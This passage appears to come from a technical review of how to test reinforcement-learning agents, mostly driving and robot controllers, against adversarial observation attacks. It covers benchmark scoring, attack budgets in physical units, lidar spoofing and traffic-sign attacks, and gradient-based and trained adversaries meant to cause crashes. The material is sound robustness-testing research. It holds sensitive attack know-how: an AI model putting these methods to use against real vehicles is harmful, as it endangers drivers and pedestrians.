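Each configuration runs at five perturbation budgets (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05). At each budget, the agent plays 40 episodes for each of three random seeds, which gives 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 in total. The seeds vary the episodes, not the training, so the results describe six particular agents and do not show how much another agent trained the same way would differ.

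The benchmark reduces the five budgets to one number. If R(ε) is the average return (total reward per episode) under attack with budget ε, and R₀ is the average return with neither attack nor defence, the normalised area under the curve is

$$\mathrm{nAUC}=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}\,R_0},\qquad \varepsilon_{\max}=0.05.$$

A score of 1 means the agent earned the same return under attack as without it. With only five budgets, the usual way to estimate the area is to join the points with straight lines. The five returns then have weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, so the two largest budgets account for 65% of the weight.

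Agents that respond very differently to attacks can receive the same score. For example, an agent that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 scores 0.75, as does one that loses about 26% of its return at every budget above zero. The first may be safe against small sensor errors and useless against larger ones, so the score should appear with the full curve of return against ε.

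These are the scores on LunarLander with no defence:

| Agent | One-step attack (FGSM) | Ten-step attack (PGD) | Attack on few values (JSMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |

The SAC agent's score barely drops under the one-step attack but falls to 0.590 under PGD. If only the one-step attack had been tested, it would have seemed the more robust of the two competent landers. Averaging the last three observations raised its PGD score to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss.

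The budgets in this table are not quite comparable. For agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, the attacker can change every observed value by up to ε. For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, ε limits the overall length of the perturbation. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.05 evenly over the lander's eight values can change each by only about 0.018. The SAC agent lost more under PGD than the DQN agent, even though its attacker had less freedom.

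The PPO scores above 1 do not indicate exceptional robustness, because this agent was a poor lander to begin with and small perturbations sometimes helped it, as Mohan and colleagues explain. Dividing by a clean return near zero also exaggerates every change. With two of the defences, the same agent's scores range from −11.7 to −16.7. A clean return of 10 and an attacked return of −166 would give a score of −16.6.

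Even for a good agent, the score depends on where zero is on the reward scale. An agent that earns a reward of 100 without an attack and 60 under attack scores 0.60. If the designers add a fixed bonus of 100 to every episode, the same behaviour earns 200 and 160 and scores 0.80.

### An agent that may be ignoring its input

On the highway task, the PPO agent scores 1.000 under all three attacks, with or without any of the defences, across 21 cells and 12,600 episodes. Several of the defences distort observations enough to cut the SAC agent's score on this task to between 0.15 and 0.55, but the PPO agent's score does not change. Mohan and colleagues call the highway task largely robust to attack and do not discuss the PPO agent's scores separately.

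The agent may choose the same action whatever it observes. This is inferred from the scores, and the benchmark does not test it. In traffic, changing a single action alters the positions and speeds that follow, and usually the return as well, so identical returns suggest that the perturbations never changed the agent's actions. For example, false observations would not affect a policy that always slows down, because it ignores its observations.

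Other explanations are possible. A software fault could have kept the altered observations from reaching this agent, although the same library did change the PPO agent's scores on LunarLander. The agent might also use its observations but prefer one action so strongly that none of these changes could tip the balance. Four checks would help to separate these cases:

1. Record the observation that actually enters the network, and confirm that it differs from the true one.
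2. Count how often the agent chooses each action in unattacked episodes. If it nearly always chooses the same one, it may be ignoring its input.
3. Repeat the same episodes with a fixed action, once for each available action. If one of these runs matches the agent's return episode by episode, the policy is constant in practice.
4. Replace the agent's observations with ones from unrelated moments. If its actions stay the same, it is not using them to decide.

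The last check also works on one part of the observation at a time. An agent might respond to its own speed but ignore the vehicles around it, so it would look robust to an attack on their positions. A low collision rate from an agent that ignores traffic should not count as a success in a comparison of defences, because it shows only that this traffic does not require the agent to react.

### ARB4WM and agents with a learned world model

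*ARB4WM* covers agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of how their surroundings change. An encoder compresses each camera image, and a network with memory combines the result with past images and actions to form an internal state. An actor uses this state to choose the next action, and a critic uses it to estimate future reward. The agent trains on simulated futures that its own model generates.

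The benchmark tests four such agents on 20 simulated tasks, with 20 runs per setting. Ten tasks involve a robot arm, and the other ten range from balancing a pole to walking. A false image can disturb several parts of the agent, so the benchmark compares five goals for the attacker. The last column shows how often each goal led to the strongest attack across the 80 agent-task pairs.

| What the perturbation tries to do | Strongest in |
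|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate of future reward | 32 pairings |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Move the choice of action away from the normal one | 12 |
| Move the internal state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Make the state inferred from the image disagree with the model's prediction | 4 |

The first attack's success is surprising because in a Dreamer agent the actor chooses the action and the critic mainly guides training. The attack probably works because both use the same internal state, so a perturbation that misleads the critic also misleads the actor. A tester who tried only the most obvious attack on the choice of action, moving it away from the normal one, would have missed the strongest attack in most pairings.

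This benchmark also reports a normalised area under the curve, but it divides by a fixed number (1,000 for the balancing and walking tasks, 1 for the robot arm) instead of the agent's own clean return. A balancing or walking agent that averages 859 without an attack would therefore score 0.859 even if attacks had no effect on it. The score reflects both skill and robustness, so it is not comparable with a RoAd-RL score.

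With the fixed divisor, the robot arm's score is simply its average success rate across budgets, which is an advantage over a score that needs further interpretation. The agent R2-Dreamer succeeded in 98% of unattacked runs. Its average success rate across budgets was 87% under random noise and 50% when the attack targeted the critic. Failure means not completing the task, so it includes harmless cases such as not reaching a button in time.

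The benchmark's overall averages include the random noise along with the five real attacks, which makes the agents look more robust. R2-Dreamer's average for the robot arm is 0.612 with the noise and 0.560 without it.

Across four of the balancing and walking tasks, R2-Dreamer's average score was 0.581 when the attacker altered every image, 0.749 when it altered only those in the first half of the episode and 0.808 when it altered only those in the second. Altering every second image gave 0.771, and altering every fourth gave 0.937. According to *ARB4WM*, early attacks do more harm because the false images stay in the agent's memory. But an early attack can also leave the robot in a bad position, such as lying on the ground, for more of the episode. Clearing the agent's memory when the attack stops would help separate the two effects.

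### Why lost reward is a poor stand-in for crashes

Most of the benchmark results above measure reward, which usually combines safety with speed, comfort or energy use. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward for legged robots depends mainly on how accurately the robot follows its speed command. An adversary that minimises this reward may make the robot walk at the wrong speed without making it fall. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised their adversary for every step on which the robot stayed up, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints.

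Agents with the same collision rate can also earn very different rewards. In the aircraft study, two agents each collided in 11.8% of episodes, but one averaged −0.02 and the other −0.23. The reward gives 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision, −0.5 for a conflict and a tiny penalty for each step. Without the conflict penalty, the first agent would average about 0.69 and the second about 0.74, so the second would score higher. Its lower reward must therefore come from conflicts, of which it had about 1.9 per episode, compared with about 1.4 for the first. Conflicts matter for safety, but the lower reward does not indicate more collisions.

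A loss of reward does not always show that a robot failed. Pan and colleagues attacked HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot, and measured the reward over the first 500 steps. With a budget of 0.005, the one-step attack cut HalfCheetah's reward from 8,257 to 3,448. The standard version of that task does not end an episode when the robot falls, so the lower reward shows only that it ran less well. Hopper's reward fell from 3,061 to 1,703. This could mean that the robot hopped normally and fell after about 280 steps, or that it stayed upright for all 500 steps but earned reward at a little over half its usual rate.

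The SAC lander's score of 0.590 is just as ambiguous. Its best average return in training was 286, so the score corresponds to a return of about 169. If every safe landing earned 286 and every crash −100, the lander would have crashed in 30% of episodes. But the lower return could also come from episodes in which the lander hovered until time ran out, burning fuel and missing the landing bonus without crashing.

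When the attack budget is large, a low return may be poor evidence of how good the agent is. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. If the attacker removes all useful information while the agent is crossing, even the best possible policy cannot cross reliably, because a safe action exists at every step but the observations don't show which one it is. A second agent trained against the same attack is a useful reference. If it also fails, the budget may be too large to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

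Testers can fix this problem by recording why each episode ended. The simulator's standard signals may not be enough. In LunarLander, the same "terminated" flag marks a safe landing, a crash and a flight out of the area. The final step's reward separates a landing (+100) from the other two (−100), and the craft's position separates a crash from a flight out of the area. The tester can then report the share of episodes that ended in failure, success or time-out, along with the return.

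## Deciding what the attacker can change and by how much

Most of the driving tests described so far limit the attacker with one number, the perturbation budget ε, and some also cap the number of steps it may attack. How realistic these limits are depends on how the false data get in. Someone who has broken into the car's computer could alter every number the agent receives, while someone with a printed sticker can alter only how one object looks to a camera.

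| Scenario | What it could alter | For how long | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered data inside the vehicle | Any observed value, including the car's own speed | As long as the malicious code runs | The car's software or internal network |
| False radio messages from other vehicles | Position, speed and heading of the sender, or of vehicles that do not exist | While the sender is in radio range | A transmitter and, where messages carry digital signatures, valid credentials |
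| Spoofed satellite positioning | The car's own position, and any speed or heading derived from it | While the car is in range of the transmitter | A transmitter near the car |
| Spoofed lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) | Which objects appear in part of the view, and where | Seconds from the roadside, longer from a vehicle driving alongside | Line of sight to the sensor and some knowledge of it |
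| Interference with a camera | Part or all of the image | While the source is close enough | Proximity to the camera |
| Printed patches | The appearance of one sign or object | While it is in view, on every pass until someone removes it | The object itself |

The usual mathematical attack shifts all 26 of the left-turn agent's observed values at once. Of the scenarios in the table, only tampering inside the vehicle clearly allows this. A false radio message about one vehicle could change the four values that describe it, provided the ego vehicle gives the message priority over its own sensors. A phantom car could also replace the real nearest vehicle in the agent's observation, but this would change a few values by a large amount, unlike the small changes to many values in the usual attack.

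Tampering inside the vehicle can involve inventing objects, injecting points or replaying old scans (*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, 2024). If the car ahead slows down, for example, replayed scans can show it still moving at its earlier speed. *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs* (He, Zhao and Mori, 2024) considers an insider who maintains the agent's software and hides code in it that alters sensor readings only when the car is off-centre in a bend.

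Fan and colleagues let their adversary read the agent's observations and actions but change only the observations, because changing actions would require higher privileges. They call this a black-box attack, although both of their methods compute perturbations from a network's gradients, so the attacker would need either the agent's network or a substitute trained to imitate it. A tester should check that the stated access is enough to run the attack.

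### Attacks on real vehicles

Earlier demonstrations of lidar spoofing used targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that could aim at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. An attack that erases objects from the lidar's view succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed. The car takes 5.4 seconds to cover the 90 metres between those two distances.

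A newer version of the attack works on sensors that check whether returning pulses are their own. It removed over 96% of the measured points within a sector 20 degrees wide. At 45 metres, such a sector is about 16 metres across, enough to hide an oncoming car and whatever is beside it.

The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. They also attacked a vehicle driving itself with the open-source software Autoware, and the vehicle failed to detect a car-sized object in front of it. This object-removal test ran at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, so the high-speed test and the self-driving test were separate experiments.

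Other lidar attacks need less equipment or have a different target. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors and no electronics to add false objects and hide real ones in controlled real-world tests. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) falsified a vehicle's estimate of its own position and demonstrated the attack on a moving robot. A car usually has less than a metre between its side and the lane marking, so even a small position error can take it out of its lane.

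The survey *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists conditions under which erasing an object leads to a collision. The attack has to be almost continuous, the object close and moving, and the car more reliant on lidar than on its other sensors.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had fooled a production car, the first success against a commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks could succeed every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but that overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign after recognising it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool the camera during the whole approach, because the system will store the sign after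 a single correct reading.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate against two commercial systems, with ten passes per scenario. The team tested on a sunny afternoon and cleared each car's memory between passes. An attack counted as a success if the car's display showed the wrong sign, so the result does not show that a car changed its speed.

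"Physical" tests can also be much less demanding than this. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from various distances and angles. A sign 20 centimetres wide at 5 metres fills as much of the image as a 60-centimetre sign at 15 metres, so distances from such a test need rescaling before they can be applied to a road.

Sign attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) classifies several printed patterns as white-box attacks and several attacks that use projected light, lasers or shadows as black-box.

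*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulates camera interference as blur from sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, and as coloured strips from electromagnetic signals. The attacker cannot inspect or query the driving agent. The tests ran only in the CARLA simulator, so they show how an agent responds to such images but not how easily someone could produce them on a moving car.

### Limits on size and duration

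A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation that changes several values at once. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th observed value, three common choices are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

The size of an attack on an observation can be measured by the largest change to any single value (L∞), the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2), or the sum of the absolute changes (L1). If the observation has 26 values, a limit of 0.05 on the largest change lets the attacker shift every value by 0.05, for a total change of 1.3. A limit of 0.05 on the Euclidean length allows a shift of 0.05 in one value, or about 0.01 in every value.

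*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* shows how easily a limit on each value can be confused with a limit on the perturbation's overall length. Its adversary may change each value by up to ε. Its random-noise test, also labelled ε = 0.05, draws perturbations from a sphere of radius 0.05. If that radius limits overall length, the noise typically shifts each value by only a fifth of the adversary's limit. In that case, the agents react mildly to noise partly because the perturbations are smaller.

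A single ε for all features also doesn't account for differences between sensors. Lidar usually measures distance to within centimetres, while a distance estimated from a single camera image can be wrong by metres. A tester can give each feature its own limit εᵢ, based on measured sensor errors or on what a particular attacker could change, and set it to zero for features the attacker cannot reach. If the test also varies the road or the traffic, those changes need a separate limit. He, Huang and Lv (2024), for example, bound perturbations of observations and of the environment's dynamics separately.

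The budget also includes how many steps can be attacked. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* allows an attack at all 30 steps of the left turn, while *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* allows at most five. A cap may do little to protect the agent if the adversary times its attacks well. Against Fan and colleagues' PPO agent, one-step perturbations at every time step caused collisions in 98% of episodes, with an average of 17.4 attacked steps. An adversary limited in how many steps it could attack caused collisions in 96% of episodes, with an average of 2.5 attacked steps.

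A cap on steps does not fix how long an attack lasts, because the length of a step varies between tests. The roadside lidar attack is continuous, whereas an adversary capped at five steps can pick any five in an episode. The specification should therefore include the attack's duration in seconds and whether the attacked steps must be consecutive.

For some attacks, ε is the wrong kind of limit. A printed patch can change the pixels it covers by as much as the printer allows, but it covers a limited area. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of more than 460,000 lidar scans, limits attacks in physical terms: the number of injected points, the width of the sector from which points disappear, and how the attack builds up over time.

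### Converting ε into metres

The budget ε applies to the numbers that enter the agent's network, which designers have usually rescaled. If they replace a quantity x with (x − c)/s, where c and s are constants, a change of ε in the rescaled number is a change of s × ε in the original. The table gives some common conversions for the budgets in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*.

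| ε | Distance, divided by 200 m | Distance from 0 to 200 m, rescaled to −1 to 1 | Speed, divided by 15 m/s | Angle, divided by 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 m | 1 m | 0.15 m/s | 1.8° |
| 0.03 | 6 m | 3 m | 0.45 m/s | 5.4° |
| 0.05 | 10 m | 5 m | 0.75 m/s | 9° |
| 0.07 | 14 m | 7 m | 1.05 m/s | 12.6° |

It isn't clear which column applies to the left-turn studies, because their descriptions of what the agent observes don't include a divisor, though some give the 200-metre range. Without rescaling, ε = 0.05 would mean an error of 5 centimetres. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the SAC agent crashed in 93.5% of episodes at this budget. It would be very surprising if so small an error caused that many crashes, so the observations were probably rescaled. Some training software instead divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, in which case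 the same ε corresponds to a different physical amount for each feature.

A tester with access to the code can quickly check how distance in the simulator relates to the agent's input by moving a simulated car 10 metres and recording how much the input changes.

The conversion also shows that the same ε can allow a large error in one measurement and a small one in another. At 0.05, under the 200-metre scaling, the attacker can make a car 45 metres away appear 55 metres away, an error far beyond normal lidar noise. The same budget changes the car's observed speed by only 0.75 m/s, which is much closer to ordinary measurement error. A 9-degree error in bearing shifts the observed position of a car 45 metres away sideways by 7 metres, about two lanes.

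A large ε can also have little effect. He, Zhao and Mori shifted an agent's position and angle readings by 0.1 and 0.3 in a racing simulator, but the attacks almost never succeeded. The agent could choose only five steering angles, so the false readings rarely changed its choice. Replacing the chosen angle with a neighbouring one succeeded in about 60% or 78% of attacks, depending on when the attack was active. The offsets in the false readings were fixed, so a better-chosen perturbation might have done more damage.

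### What a 10-metre error does to a braking car

The stopping distance of 14.8 metres from 15 m/s comes from the formula v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the braking rate, here 7.6 m/s². Suppose a car at that speed believes an obstacle is 10 metres farther away than it is, and brakes at the last moment that still seems safe. It starts braking 4.8 metres from the obstacle and hits it at

$$\sqrt{15^2-2\times7.6\times4.8}\approx12.3\ \text{m/s},$$

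or about 44 km/h.

If the car overestimates the distance by e metres, the impact speed is √(2ae), up to the car's original speed, where a is its braking deceleration. At 7.5 m/s², an error of 2 metres gives an impact speed of 5.5 m/s, and 6 metres gives 9.5 m/s. Impact speed rises steeply for small errors, so an attack budget that looks modest can still allow a hard collision. The risk of injury also depends on factors other than speed.

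The false reading also has to last long enough. At 15 m/s, the car takes two-thirds of a second to cover the 10 metres in which it should have been braking. If the attack lasts only five steps of a tenth of a second, the car starts braking 7.5 metres late and hits the obstacle at 10.7 m/s. The example assumes an agent that leaves no safety margin when braking. An agent that normally starts braking 10 metres early would stop in time despite the full error.

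### Physical consistency

*Sharpening the Spear* limits the largest change to keep perturbations consistent with real-world dynamics, but the limit does not achieve this because it applies to each value and each step separately. Suppose an oncoming car approaches a stationary ego vehicle at 15 m/s, and is 45 metres away at one step and 30 metres away a second later. If an attacker adds 10 metres at the first step and subtracts 10 at the next, the car appears to cover 35 metres in that second, while its observed speed is still about 15 m/s.

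A simple check compares the observed change in distance with the observed closing speed. If d̂ is the observed distance, v̂ the observed closing speed and Δt the length of a step, the test can require that

$$\left|\hat d_{t+1}-\hat d_t+\hat v_t\,\Delta t\right|\le\tau,$$

where τ allows for acceleration and sensor noise. In the example, the left-hand side is 20 metres. Acceleration of 7.6 m/s² could account for only 3.8 metres in one second.

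A constant error of 10 metres passes this check because it doesn't affect the change in distance between steps. The initial jump to 10 metres fails the check, unless the attack begins when the other car first comes into range. When τ is close to zero, an attacker who builds up the error gradually must also understate the closing speed. If the error grows at 0.75 m/s, it takes about 13 seconds to reach 10 metres. The check is weaker when steps are long. With one-second steps and a tolerance of 3.8 metres per step, the attacker can reach 10 metres in three steps.

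Similar checks apply to cameras. Sahu and colleagues observe that attacked images often disagree with those from overlapping cameras or with the previous frame, and they built a detector that looks for both. *ATLAS* fixes each phantom object either in the world, as for an attacker at the roadside, or relative to the car, as for an attacker driving alongside. An adversary without such constraints may cause crashes with observations that a simple plausibility check would reject. Any such check on the vehicle should be switched on during the test.

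### Are worst-case perturbations a fair test?

Critics of these tests can point out that few real attackers could read the agent's whole observation, calculate the most harmful change and insert it before the agent acts. An attacker with that much control over the car's computer might have simpler ways to cause a crash. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* calls continuous attacks unrealistic, because dangerous moments are rare in real driving. Its own adversary attacks at most five steps, which makes the timing more realistic, but it still calculates its perturbations from the agent's network, which a real attacker is less likely to have access to.

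*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* justifies using digital attacks on the grounds that physical ones are costly, sensitive to conditions and often hard to generalise. These are good reasons to use digital attacks to find weaknesses, but they do not show that the resulting crash rate predicts how often the agent would crash in real use.

Another defence is that the adversary represents uncertainty from any source. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* justifies worst-case perturbations by citing unpredictable perception errors and measurement noise, without assuming an attacker. He, Huang and Lv also use their adversary to represent uncertainty in the environment. On this view, the test measures the agent's safety margin, the largest error it can tolerate before it crashes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024),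 a survey, adds that good average behaviour is not enough because a single driving failure can have severe consequences.

An attack test is most useful as evidence about ordinary sensor errors when the agent passes. If no perturbation within the budget can cause a crash, then no error within the budget can, whether it comes from an attacker, fog or a loose sensor. But this requires a search that comes close to the true worst case and a budget that covers the errors the vehicle will meet. The budget has to be in physical units, because an ε of 0.05 without a unit can't be compared with a sensor's data sheet.

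The result is harder to interpret when the agent fails. A collision rate of 90% means that the adversary found a harmful sequence of errors in 90% of episodes, but it is weak evidence of how often such errors would arise by chance. If a crash required all 26 values to be wrong in particular directions, and each error were independently equally likely to go either way, the chance of that combination at one step would be about one in 67 million. If a crash required only the distance to one oncoming car to be wrong in a particular direction, the chance would be one in two. Repeating the attack on one feature at a time shows which of these cases the agent is closer to.

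The SAC agent in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* crashed in 0.6% of episodes at ε = 0.01 and in 64.6% at ε = 0.03. If the 200-metre scaling applies, its tolerance for distance errors, with the other features also under attack, lies between 2 and 6 metres. That is a comfortable margin against ordinary noise for a car with a working lidar, but it is a concern for a car that estimates distance by camera, because a 10% error at 45 metres is already 4.5 metres.

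The margin does not cover missing or phantom objects, so these need separate tests. If lidar spoofing hides a car 45 metres away and the agent's input then shows the maximum distance of 200 metres, the input has changed by 155 metres, or ε = 0.775. An agent that withstands every perturbation up to 0.05 may still turn in front of the hidden car.

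## Building an attack strong enough to be informative

An attack on a trained agent is a search for harmful observations, and it may miss the worst ones. A weak attack can therefore make a vulnerable agent look robust. If an attack causes crashes in 40% of episodes, the worst attack within the same limits causes them in at least 40%, apart from sampling error, and possibly in all of them.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated walking robots, running each attack for 50 episodes. The standard agents used PPO. The defended agents used a version of PPO that penalises any change in action when the observation changes slightly. The table gives average total rewards, and a lower number means the attack did more harm.

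| Attack | Hopper, standard | Hopper, defended | Ant, standard | Ant, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 3,705 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 2,710 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Guided by value estimates | 1,464 | 3,789 | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,652 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Guided by newly trained value estimates | 794 | 1,130 | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,076 | −872 | 2,511 |

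The learned adversary cut the defended Hopper agent's reward by 71%, but under the attack guided by value estimates the agent scored slightly higher than it did with no attack. A tester who ran only the value-guided attack would have called the agent immune. Which attacks do the most harm also changes from agent to agent. Against this agent, plain noise did more harm than the value-guided attack. For the last two attacks, Zhang and colleagues report the best of many settings. This favours those attacks in the comparison, but a tester who wants the worst case should do the same.

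### Random noise and gradient steps

The simplest attack adds a random number between −ε and ε to each observed value. It needs no knowledge of the agent, but most of the errors cancel out. If the left-turn agent's acceleration depended equally on all 26 of its observed values, shifting every value by ε in the harmful direction would change the acceleration about nine times as much as typical random noise would.

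The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds that direction from the slope of the network:

$$\hat s=s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s L(s)\bigr).$$

Here L is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the distance between the agent's action and its normal one. The gradient measures how L responds to each observed value, and the attack uses only the gradient's sign. If L were linear, this would be the best possible perturbation. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the observation changes, so a single large step may produce a harmless perturbation.

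Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slope after each one:

$$u^{0}=s,\qquad u^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\bigl(u^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_u L(u^k))\bigr).$$

The operator Π returns the observation to the allowed set if a step leaves it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 steps of size α = 0.05ε, which can cover a distance of 1.25ε and so reach the edge of the budget. Ten steps of that size would cover at most ε/2, so the test would in effect use only half the budget.

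The SAC lander in the RoAd-RL benchmark scored almost the same under a one-step gradient attack but lost about 40% of its score under a ten-step one. But adding steps doesn't help if L is the wrong quantity to optimize. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested agents that must reach a goal in a small two-dimensional world. A standard agent's average return was 4.08 without an attack and 4.06 under ten-step PGD designed to make the agent's preferred action look bad. A much cruder attack cut the return to −20.75 by comparing 32 candidate observations at each step and keeping the one that led to the worst action in the true state.

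PGD changed the agent's preferred action in only 28% of the visited states, although a change was possible in at least 47%. It also did not account for whether the new action was harmful.

### What the perturbation should aim for

Maximal action difference (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, the attack solves

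$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr).$$

If the only action is acceleration, this is the squared change in acceleration divided by its variance. The gradient is zero at the true observation, where the difference is at its minimum, so a search that starts there never moves. Adding a little random noise to the steps fixes this.

A more serious weakness is that a different action may be safer. If the agent is about to accelerate into a closing gap, the largest change available is hard braking, which could prevent a crash. Liu, Guo and colleagues found in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) that MAD was effective at reducing reward but often failed to cause safety violations. On one task, it caused fewer violations than random noise did.

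Value-guided attacks use a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. The attack looks for the observation that leads to the worst action:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ Q\bigl(s,\pi(\hat s)\bigr).$$

The attack has to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)), with the true state s in the first position. Suppose an oncoming car is 45 metres away and the agent should wait. An attack that minimises Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) may report the car at 40 metres, because that situation has a lower value, and the agent will still wait. An attack that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) searches instead for a reading that makes the agent go. The 2020 paper identifies this mistake in earlier work and reports that the corrected attack was more successful. Standard PPO estimates only the value of a state, V(s), and an attack that minimises V(ŝ) has the same flaw.

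A poor critic can also make the attack fail. Zhang and colleagues' "Robust Sarsa" attack trains a new critic on runs of the frozen agent and penalises value estimates that change sharply after a tiny change in action. It is the second-strongest attack in every column of the table above.

An attack guided by a critic can even be less effective than MAD. Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked a small robot car on an indoor track, using a critic that predicted safety violations. The critic's estimates hardly varied across the perturbations the budget allowed, so the attack mostly reduced the throttle, and the robot left the track in 3 of 10 runs. MAD, with full access to the policy network, drove it off the track in all 5 runs.

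### Training an adversary against the frozen agent

All of these attacks choose a perturbation for the present step. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can prepare a crash several steps ahead. It learns a rule ν that maximises its own expected reward,

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar r_t\Bigr],\qquad \hat s_t=\Pi_{B(s_t)}\bigl(s_t+\nu(s_t)\bigr).$$

At each step, the adversary's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The agent acts on the perturbed state, and the adversary receives a reward r̄, which in Zhang and colleagues' version is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. After a batch of runs, PPO updates the adversary while the agent stays fixed. Against the standard Ant agent, the Robust Sarsa attack made the robot stop, while the learned adversary made it walk backwards.

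The main weakness of trained adversaries is that their training can fail without an obvious sign. Venkatesh and colleagues trained five adversaries for 40,000 steps each to make a defended agent drop a balanced pole. Four never ended an episode during training, so they had nothing to learn from, and the agent's perfect scores against them are not evidence of robustness. A reward that grew with the pole's tilt and the cart's displacement reduced these failures from four to two. A tester should therefore check the adversary's training record for crashes before trusting a low crash rate.

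An adversary's strength also depends partly on chance. Venkatesh and colleagues trained three adversaries in the same way against standard agents on a small grid, and the agents' average returns under the three had a standard deviation of 158 around a mean of −612. It is safer to train several adversaries, pick the strongest on one set of episodes and report its results on new ones, because an adversary picked using the reported episodes will look stronger than it is.

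An attacker without access to the agent's network can build a substitute for it. In simulation, Fan, Jiang and colleagues used 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying per agent to train a model that predicts the next observation. From the same recordings and further practice in a copy of the environment, they trained a substitute policy and a score for how much a state differs from those in the recordings. They then used PGD to search for observations that would lead the substitute towards unsafe-looking states.

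On the real robot, the same method forced the agent off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise never did in 5 runs. Attacks were still weaker without access to the policy network, so a tester who has the network should use it. Without that access, the share of steps that broke a limit, counting those missed after the robot left the track, fell from 82% to 65% for this method and from 84% to 35% for MAD.

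### Rewarding crashes instead of lost reward

The left-turn reward consists mostly of speed. An agent that drives at 13.1 m/s and crashes on step 17 has earned about 14 points. If an adversary makes the car brake to a standstill and stay there, the agent earns about 1. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward therefore has a much stronger incentive to stop the car than to crash it.

For this reason, Fan and colleagues (2024) give their adversary a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They do not compare it with an adversary trained on negated reward, so their results do not show how many more collisions an adversary causes when rewarded this way.

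Liu and colleagues attacked agents in other tasks, where the agents learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. The cost counts the steps on which an agent breaks a limit, such as a top speed. One simulated car had an average cost of 0.2 per episode without an attack. MAD, restricted to risky moments, raised it to 3.7, and an attack that maximised a critic's estimate of future cost raised it to 184. The car's reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so a tester who measured only reward would have seen an improvement.

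An attack that maximised the agent's reward was just as harmful on this task, and on another it caused more than twice the cost of the cost-maximising attack. The agent was already earning nearly the highest reward possible within the safety limit, so it could earn much more only by breaking that limit. The attack should work less well on the left turn, where a crash ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward.

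Safety cost can understate the strength of an attack. Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that the total cost on one drone task fell at large attack budgets, although violations per step kept rising. The attack was ending 94% of episodes early, which left fewer steps on which to count violations. A collision rate avoids this problem because a crash counts the same however early it happens.

### Attacking the left turn at a few chosen moments

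Fan and colleagues' *Less is More* is the origin of the sparse attack that later left-turn studies use. The adversary decides when to attack as well as how:

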